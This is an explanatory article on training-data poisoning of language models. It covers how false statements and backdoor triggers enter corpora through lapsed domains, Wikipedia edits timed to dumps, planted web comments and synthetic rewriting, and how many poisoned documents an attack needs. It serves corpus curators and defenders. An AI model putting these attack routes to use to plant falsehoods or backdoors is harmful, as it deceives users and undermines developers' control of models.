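# Training-data poisoning: how false statements enter language models and why source checks can miss them

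## How a language model picks up a false statement from its training text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, which learn from a collection of texts called the training corpus. Training-data poisoning means placing text, called the poison, in that corpus to change what the model says or does. Much of any large corpus comes from the web, where anyone can publish, so a false statement can get in because someone planted it deliberately or because someone made a mistake years ago and other people copied it.

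An invented example is a small road bridge, little known outside its valley, that opened in 1913. Somebody once swapped two digits, and several web pages now give the year as 1931. This error makes a good test because both years are plausible for a bridge, nothing else in the corpus depends on the date, and few readers would notice the mistake.

### From web pages to an assistant

Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare name is several. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence uses a list of 250,624 tokens for its larger models, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six open models. A model consists of numbers called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers. The smallest K2-Horizon model has about 0.9 billion of them and the largest has over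 375 billion.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. Four of the K2-Horizon models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night would need over a hundred thousand years to read that much, so nobody has read the corpus in full. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. The K2 Team then ran what it calls mid-training, which applies the same method to a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

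Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It may include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These stages mostly shape behaviour. According to the K2 Team, pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, so a model would normally learn the date of a bridge then. Post-training does not reliably remove the effects of false statements seen in pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted false comparisons during pretraining and could still measure their effect after two rounds of post-training.

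Text can also reach a model after its initial training. In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model further on new text by the same next-token method, as a hospital might do with medical literature. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt, so the answer draws on both those documents and the model's training.

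### What the training objective rewards

Next-token training minimises a quantity called the loss. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, define it as a sum over every token of every document in the corpus. With $C$ for the corpus and $|d|$ for the number of tokens in a document $d$, it comes to:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{d \in C} \; \sum_{k=1}^{|d|} \bigl[-\log p_\theta(d_k \mid d_1, \dots, d_{k-1})\bigr]$$

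Here $d_k$ is the $k$-th token of the document, $d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives with parameters $\theta$. Each term is zero if the model gave probability 1 to the token that came next, and it grows as that probability falls. Training repeatedly takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

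The formula contains only tokens and parameters. It has no term for whether a sentence is true. It also has no term for who wrote the sentence, though the author's name may appear among the preceding tokens.

Suppose the corpus contains the words "the bridge opened in" five times in similar contexts, followed four times by 1931 and once by 1913, the true year. Treat each year as a single token. If the model gives probability $p$ to 1931 and the remainder to 1913, these five sentences add $-4\log p - \log(1-p)$ to the loss. This sum is smallest at $p = 4/5$, where it is about 2.5. If the model gave 1913 a probability of 99%, the sum would be about 18.4. Training on these five sentences therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the corpus, even though the more frequent year is false.

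A model is more likely to pick up a false statement when the wrong pages agree. If two pages give the true year, 1913, and four others each give a different wrong year, the model assigns a third of the probability to 1913 and a sixth to each wrong year. Its most probable answer is then correct even though most of the pages are wrong. If the four wrong pages all copied 1931 from one another, 1931 gets two thirds of the probability and becomes the most probable answer.

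Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when correct and false answers are equally common. Small models were trained from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, and smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to answer length. Models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule that was constructed differently, so consistency does not always prevent such a preference. A model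 can in principle work out that a sum is wrong, but it cannot work out the opening year of an obscure bridge from other facts, so I see no reason to expect better filtering of false statements of that kind.

Models do not steadily get better at rejecting plausible falsehoods as pretraining continues. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives a model examples that are obviously true or obviously false, and the model then judges surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging these statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

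### Learning which texts to rely on

A model can still learn which kinds of text tend to be reliable, because this helps it predict other text. A good encyclopedia article agrees with many other documents, so learning what it says lowers the model's loss on them more than learning what an angry forum post says.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements, with no questions to check them against. The model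 made more use of the new statements whose tag had always marked accurate ones. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the researchers had not built in any mechanism to produce it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar effect with markers that work like website names, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) hypothesises that models given web addresses learn to favour useful sources.

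In these cases the model learns which text helps to predict other text, and text that helps with prediction can still be inaccurate. A local-history site may be right about nearly everything and wrong about the bridge. Looking respectable also seems to matter little. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained an already trained model on thousands of synthetic documents supporting a false claim, and varied whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. The choice made no clear difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more, and five web pages that plainly agree on 1931 do both.

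### How recall builds up and fades

A model rarely learns a fact from a single reading. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of a partly trained model and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The probability of the relevant words jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. The gain faded with the logarithm of the number of steps since the exposure, so about as much was lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Recall builds up when the next exposure arrives before the effect of the last one has worn off. Chang and colleagues inferred that there is a threshold frequency below which a model will never learn a fact, however long the training lasts.

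That would explain why models do poorly on obscure subjects, and it suggests that many would guess when asked about the bridge. But the rule has exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts from a corpus into the models trained on it, found that models forget some facts that occur more than a thousand times and learn some that occur ten times or fewer. The literature summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025) also consistently shows that larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions.

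A model trained on repeated copies of the same text can learn to recite it without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught each model to answer questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. With one fixed biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, it answered 96.6% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to how the models stored the facts. After varied training, they could read a person's employer from the model's internal state as soon as the name had appeared. After training on one fixed text, they mostly could not do this until just before the employer came up in the recitation.

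Chang and colleagues had found paraphrases no better than exact copies. The model learned more from exact copies at first but forgot it faster, and it ended at about the same level either way. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences that go into one update. Paraphrasing helps with small batches, where pure repetition makes the model overfit, but large batches prevent overfitting even without paraphrasing. Fuller rewriting helped with both small and large batches. In a run that imitated real pretraining, a model initially answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about new documents correctly. Accuracy rose to 37.2% when the documents were repeated, 37.5% when they were paraphrased, and 42.3% when they were recast as blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages. The documents were research papers, court opinions and medical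 cases, so the figures may not carry over to a single date. But they suggest that a model would learn the date 1931 better from a tourist guide, a quiz answer and a cycling blog than from one page copied many times.

A model that has stopped answering 1931 may still lean towards it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a finished model twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when every fact was taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact was taught through varied examples. Retention depended on the form of the later facts, while the way the earlier fact had been taught made no clear difference. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, typically 69% of the original rise in that fact's likelihood remained.

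### Four histories of one wrong answer

Suppose a user asks when the bridge opened and the assistant replies 1931. There are four quite different ways this could have come about.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model could give the year 1913 to almost everyone and 1931 only to a user whose question included a certain odd phrase. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor.

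A planted falsehood is a false statement that a model learned from its training text. It needs no trigger, so it affects the answer for anyone who asks about it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies this case. A planted falsehood is in one sense easier to find than a backdoor, since the right question exposes it, but a tester would have to think of asking about that particular subject out of everything the model might be wrong about.

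A false statement can also be an honest error that a careless curator (whoever selects the texts for a corpus) lets in. This is not strictly poisoning, because nobody meant to change the model. The training loss is the same for the same tokens, however, and nobody can distinguish an honest error from a planted falsehood by testing the finished model. Unlike poisoning, an honest error involves no attacker and no sudden increase in new pages, and it may appear in an otherwise careful reference work that any quality filter would accept.

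Finally, a model may have the right year in its weights but retrieve a page with the wrong one. Tian and Rizoiu give a real example of bad source selection: in 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web pages. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, models relied more on claims in documents in the prompt than on claims made by the user. *The SMeL Test* (2025) checks whether a model can disregard a bad source. It gives the model one plainly untrustworthy document that contains an answer, and the model is expected to abstain. This is the easiest of the four cases to repair, because blocking the page can be enough, whereas in the other three the error is in the weights.

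### What it means for a model to believe something

Researchers often write that a poisoned model "believes" a falsehood. Applied to a model, "belief" means only a consistent, measurable tendency to assert a statement, choose it over alternatives and act on it, and does not imply inner experience.

The easiest way to measure whether a model has picked up a false statement is to probe it directly, either by asking about that one fact or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the true and false answers. Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities, and counted an attack as successful when the false answer was more probable. Slocum and colleagues used stricter tests, checking whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, whether it maintains the claim when challenged and after further reasoning, and whether it represents the claim internally as it does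 true statements.

These measures can give different results. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities and found that the models favored the false capital on nearly every direct probe but chose it in only a minority of decisions in a game that depended on the same fact. For the bridge, a direct probe would ask for the opening year, and a second test might ask whether soldiers could have marched across it in 1916. A model that answers 1931 to the first question and yes to the second has picked up the false date but not the belief that the bridge opened then.

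## Finding the places where false text can enter a corpus

The wrong date for the bridge could reach a corpus by several routes, and a curator has to inspect each one at the point where outsiders can still change the text. For a ready-made dataset, that point may come after the publisher has finished reviewing it. For an encyclopedia, it is when someone copies it. For an ordinary web page, it may be any day the comment section is open.

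### Lists of addresses

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each. Publishers release them in this form because the files would take up too much space, or because of copyright and privacy law. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the files from those addresses. This may happen years after the publisher checked them, and an address may by then return something different.

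Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how a stranger could use that gap. Owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what every address under it returns. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. Old lists had the largest share of images on lapsed domains, with 4.5% in FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. New lists are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000.

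People were still downloading these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and recognised downloaders by the pattern of their requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier attacks by checking for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no attacks. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset for which they had the original images, had changed both, but it belonged to a domain-name speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

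Harmless changes are far more common than tampering. Of the 3.3 million images in that dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. A site that resizes its pictures changes every file, so a curator cannot treat a changed file as evidence of tampering. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, which are fingerprints of the original files, but a curator who rejects every file that doesn't match its hash also loses the files with harmless changes.

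These measurements all concern images whose captions stay fixed in the list. If a text dataset were also a list of links, the buyer of a lapsed domain would control the training text itself. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, avoid this by distributing stored copies, so every user gets the same text. For them, the risk is false text that is on a page when somebody makes the copy.

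### Copies of an encyclopedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers normally train on periodic copies that Wikipedia provides, called dumps, because it forbids crawling the live site. A dump preserves whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. If the bridge article gave 1931 for only ten minutes and the program copied it then, that dump will always give 1931, even after editors correct the live article.

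In 2022, the program that copied English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within about half an hour. A vandal who didn't know the schedule would rarely happen to edit an article just before it was copied.

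They then estimated how many articles someone could have changed in this way. An edit can fail because it comes too late for the dump, or because it comes so early that editors undo it first. If $a$ is the time between the predicted copying moment and the edit, and $N$ is the number of articles, the expected share of false edits that end up in the dump is at least:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - r_i(a)\bigr)\bigl(1 - m_i(a)\bigr)$$

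$m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ might miss the dump and 0 otherwise, and $r_i(a)$ is the probability that editors undo the edit before the program copies the article. Where the copying time was uncertain, Carlini and colleagues assumed the time that was worst for the attacker. They took the speed of reverts from 18 months of real edits, in which about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. They changed nothing on Wikipedia themselves. The best choice of $a$ gave 0.065, the 6.5% that people quote from this work.

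The 6.5% figure assumes that someone makes one false edit to every article and that no other defences stop them. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, and Carlini and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever reach such rates. They also used hindsight to choose the best timing. But someone targeting a single article could try again if the first edit failed. The figure is therefore more useful as a rough, cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia somebody could falsify.

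The estimate also depends on how fast editors undid the edits they caught. If nobody notices 1931 in an article with few readers, timing doesn't matter, because every dump will contain the error. Even errors that somebody catches can last a long time. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia staff member xcollazo (2026) counted 467 million edits that users later reversed. About 55% of the reversals came within 48 hours, but 13% took more than a year, and 35% fell in a later calendar month than the edit. This count covers every kind of reversal on all of Wikimedia's sites, including its dictionaries, so it is weak evidence about vandalism on English Wikipedia. It does suggest that on any given copying date, the sites contain plenty of text that somebody will eventually reject.

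Smaller encyclopedias can be easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Wikimedia has since changed how it makes the copies. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month dump, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in its public task tracker. Wikimedia also began replacing the old files of full page content with new exports, which it recommends as more stable. The new system draws on a stored table of page text that is updated daily, according to another ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily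 updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The 6.5% figure therefore does not carry over to the new exports, which may have quite different timing. But the old system still produces the file of current articles, and Wikimedia had no plan to remove it at the time of the change. Dropping the mid-month dump halves the number of opportunities but does not make the remaining date harder to predict.

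### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia now makes up a small part of many corpora. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of The Pile, an open corpus from 2020. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, it makes up 0.067% of the documents. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, so a curator also needs to know how strangers could add text to ordinary web pages.

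Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a planted comment reaches the finished corpus. It multiplies the probability that a crawled page has a comment section, the probability that the comment is still there after a program has extracted the page's text, and the probability that the page then passes the corpus filters:

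$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4%. They then took stored copies of such pages and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words each. After they ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to strip out menus and layout, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

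The last number combines several filters. Rules on features such as length, repetition and unusual symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those as English, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. So if somebody planted a comment on every page that had a comment section, about 0.13% of all crawled pages would enter the corpus with a planted comment, or about one in 25 of the pages with comment sections.

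These filters keep or drop whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. In one trial, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter with a score almost 300 times the threshold. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Rewording the planted comments several times did not significantly improve their survival either, which again suggests that the host page matters more than the comment. A respectable local-history page could bring the date 1931 into the corpus from a comment even if the article itself gave 1913.

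Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. If other pages passed the filters as rarely as those with comments did, planted comments would appear in about 2.4% of the final documents. However, in a separate sample, only 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account, and counting only those pages would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. A comment of 37 words is also much shorter than a typical encyclopedia article, so the number of affected documents is a poor measure of the amount of false text.

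Graf and colleagues tested the posting step on their own copies of WordPress, with default settings, rather than on real sites. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comment sections. Their estimate doesn't account for the spam filters on many real sites, or for moderators who delete comments. It also covers only one public crawl and one set of filters, and large AI companies may use others. The figures for individual stages are probably more useful to a curator than the overall estimate, since anyone with a different pipeline can measure the same stages again. They also show where defences could be added. For example, the extraction program could treat comments separately from articles.

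### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that the text of advertisements almost never reaches a corpus, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the browser runs any scripts, and advertising networks fill their slots by script. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

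Some crawlers run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held a separate document inside a frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's text. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but all of it was either suggested links from Google or stray program code, and none came from an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly. Those are part of the page, so this result gives no reason to think a crawler would miss them.

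After filtering, many developers have a language model rewrite rough web pages into cleaner prose, but planted claims can survive this step. Graf and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of the documents, and an odd phrase meant as a backdoor trigger in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

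This difference makes sense because a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning and improve the wording. It tends to keep a claim in fluent prose, which is part of the meaning, and to drop random characters, which look like errors. Rewriting therefore gives some protection against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but much less against planted falsehoods. It can also make a falsehood harder to spot, because it may turn a clumsy comment about the bridge into a neat encyclopedic sentence.

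### What a label of trust rests on

Most curators cannot inspect every page, so they sort whole sources into those they trust and those they check. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a paper in the journal *Nature Medicine*, does this for the 22 parts of The Pile. It labels a part "vulnerable" if outsiders could add misinformation without facing peer review, expert checks, government vetting or something similarly rigorous. Seven parts are vulnerable by this standard and fifteen are "stable". The reasons for the labels vary a good deal:

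| Part of The Pile | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Abstracts | stable | the US National Library of Medicine regulates it |
| arXiv (research papers) | stable | moderators screen for offensive, unscientific or plagiarised work |
| Books3 | stable | the books came from a file-sharing site, mostly invitation-only, where users voted |
| Enron Emails | stable | a US regulator recovered them during an investigation |
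| Project Gutenberg | stable | nobody can now tamper with books published before 1919 |
| Wikipedia | stable | editors police one another's work |
| OpenWebText | vulnerable | votes on Reddit are the only check on quality |
| StackExchange | vulnerable | anyone can comment |

Few of these reasons have much to do with whether the text is true. The regulator's involvement is evidence that the Enron emails are genuine, but genuine emails can contain false statements. The screening of research papers, as the supplement describes it, would not catch a wrong result in a serious paper. User votes count in favour of Books3, while OpenWebText is vulnerable because it has only votes. "Stable" mainly means that a stranger would have trouble slipping new text into the source, which is useful for judging the risk of poisoning but much less useful for catching honest errors.

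Wikipedia's place on the list is the most doubtful, for reasons given in the supplement. Anyone can edit it, even without an account, and its label depends on its reputation for careful policing by other editors. According to the supplement, vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice, and it cites Carlini and colleagues on edits timed to coincide with a dump. Policing would be weakest on an article about a bridge that few people outside the valley have heard of, so a curator could reasonably trust Wikipedia's article on aspirin and still want to check the one on the bridge.

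The labels also apply to sources, and text on one subject can come from several of them. Most of the medical terms in The Pile occur in the two PubMed parts, which are stable, but a significant share come from Common Crawl, which is vulnerable. A curator who vets only the medical literature will therefore miss some of the medical text a model is trained on.

### Errors that nobody planted

HalfLife follows text that an outsider adds on purpose, but a careless choice of sources also lets in honest errors.

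Outdated text is the most obvious case. Project Gutenberg is considered stable because its books are so old, but the supplement notes that their age also means they may contain outdated medical information. A sentence can also become false without anyone changing it. A guidebook from 1912 might correctly call a ferry the only way across the river, but if the corpus leaves out the date, a model has little evidence that the sentence is out of date. Dumps cause a similar problem, because correcting an article doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

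Readers often recognise satire from cues that text extraction removes. Suppose a local paper runs an April Fool's story in which the council apologises for opening the bridge eighteen years late, in 1931. Readers would know it was a joke from the date at the top of the page or a note at the bottom. An extraction program may discard both along with the menus, and the remaining text would read like an ordinary news report. A quality filter that favours well-written prose would probably accept it.

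When software converts scanned documents into text, small errors may be more dangerous than large ones. A badly converted page is full of broken words and strange symbols, which simple rules have a good chance of catching. But if the software misreads one digit on an otherwise clean page and turns 1913 into 1918, nothing about the page looks wrong. Separate scans will often contain different errors, so the risk is greater when many sites copy their text from the same faulty scan.

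Text written by language models can spread one error in many wordings. A model that has learned the false date 1931 for a bridge may repeat it in a travel guide, a quiz and a school worksheet, and once people publish these pages, the next crawl will find the date there. Developers can also spread the error by adding synthetic text to their own training data. The varied wording makes a model more likely to learn the error. A curator who searches the corpus for the bridge may then find twenty pages that give 1931, all worded differently, with nothing to show that they came from one model's mistake.

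## Estimating how much false text is enough

A curator who finds false text in a corpus has to decide whether there is enough of it to change the model. Some researchers measure the amount as a poison rate, here the share of training tokens that are poison. Others count poisoned documents. For any one corpus it is easy to convert between the two. If the corpus has $T$ tokens in all and contains $N$ poisoned documents with an average length of $L$ tokens, then:

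$$\text{poison rate} = \frac{N \times L}{T}$$

In one medical experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took about 2,000 articles, averaging roughly 500 tokens each.

Whether false text is measured by its share of the corpus or by the number of documents matters once the corpus grows. In the 22 trillion tokens behind four of the K2-Horizon models, a rate of 0.001% would be 220 million tokens, or 440,000 such articles. The original 2,000 articles would make up less than 0.000005%. A larger corpus protects a model against anyone who can write only a limited amount if the effect depends on the share of false text, but not if it depends on the number of false documents. In the second case, a larger corpus may even increase the risk, because it usually draws on more places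 where strangers can publish.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a real case where items from a propaganda outlet were numerous but made up a tiny share of a dataset. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 items from the outlet, Pravda's English-language site. These are at most 0.004% of Common Crawl's billions of pages. Neither the share nor the count is enough to predict what a model would learn, since the items presumably cover many subjects and filters would remove some of them.

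Share is the natural measure for damage to a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured such damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They corrupted different shares of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same design and training length. With $\varepsilon$ for the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly:

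$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both $C$ and $a$ changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If training were simple and smooth, $a$ would be 2, because a little poison would move the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the clean loss, which is flat at its minimum, would rise only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the rise in clean loss to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on data in which rare examples carry much of the information.

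They used higher poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do and did not test whether a model had learned any particular false statement. The opening year of one bridge affects only a few tokens, so a model could give the wrong year every time without a noticeable change in its perplexity.

### Experiments that fixed the share

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They mostly used a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens per model. The poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They trained separate models for each of four goals. For three of the goals, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests.

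The fourth goal, changing beliefs, needed no trigger. The poison covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. It always favoured the same item in each pair, and in the factual comparisons it always gave the wrong answer. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues generated 50 questions, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing.

Zhang and colleagues gave only example outputs for the models before post-training, because the attacks targeted conversations. They measured the effects after post-training, and three of the four attacks, including belief change, still had a measurable effect. They also tested lower poison rates, down to 0.0001%, but only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.001% was enough for that attack, but this does not establish that it is enough to change a belief.

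The 0.1% figure also covers a hundred different claims. If the comparisons shared the poison equally, each had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. The amount per claim is therefore the better guide to how much text it takes to plant one falsehood. A million tokens is still a lot of text about a single comparison, and far more than anyone is likely to have written about a small bridge.

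The vaccine result comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Daniel Alber and colleagues had a language model write false medical articles and replaced part of The Pile with them. The paper's supplement describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 31.4 billion tokens, six of them with poison rates of 0.5% or 1.0%, and models with 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens, which is close to the 100 billion in the vaccine result. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

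To measure harm, Alber and colleagues gave the models short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by the word "risks", and let them continue. People then judged hundreds of these passages in what Tian and Rizoiu describe as a blinded clinical review. At a poison rate of 0.001%, harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism. This is the increase over a clean model, not the share of passages that were harmful. It also covers a whole subject rather than individual claims. Two thousand articles can make many different false claims about vaccines, and an overall count of harmful passages does not show which of them the model picked up.

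### The 250-document result

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of that text, a larger model requires more poison, which would make it harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share.

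They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

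Souly and colleagues used the same gibberish backdoor as Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. To test the attack, they had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

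The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this did not weaken the attack.

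Souly and colleagues got similar results with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many of them were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, however many each update contains. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

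The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in attacks on fine-tuning, which trained a finished model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues don't claim that 250 web pages could make any model believe anything. They describe their backdoors as a narrow selection, leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more data, and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. Gibberish is also easy to produce, because any random output will do. The main problem with applying the result to false statements, however, is that no other text in the corpus teaches the model a different response to the trigger.

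### When true statements compete

Suppose $f$ documents give a false answer to some question and $t$ documents give the true one, all in similar words. As the earlier example of the five sentences showed, training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the corpus. The probability of the false answer therefore tends towards:

$$\frac{f}{f + t}$$

If the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, $t$ is zero. The fraction is then 1 for a corpus of any size, and the poison only has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. This fits the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked at every size.

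Training data that contains a planted falsehood usually also contains documents that give the correct fact. If 10,000 documents give the correct opening year of a famous bridge and 250 give the same wrong year, the false documents are about 2.4% of those that give a year. In a corpus ten times as large with the same mix of sources, about 100,000 documents would give the correct year, and the same 250 false ones would be about 0.25%. For a well-known fact, the number of false documents needed should therefore grow with the corpus.

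The formula is only a rough guide. It treats all documents as equally influential, and it ignores differences in wording and anything the model has learned about which sources are reliable. A falsehood must appear often enough for the model to learn it at all, as well as often enough to outweigh the truth.

The experiments are consistent with the idea that false text has less effect when it competes with accurate text on the same subject. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens were enough to make the models reliably produce gibberish after the trigger. In the vaccine experiment, a million tokens of poison, more than twice as much, had to compete with accurate text about vaccines and raised harmful content by only 4.8%. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

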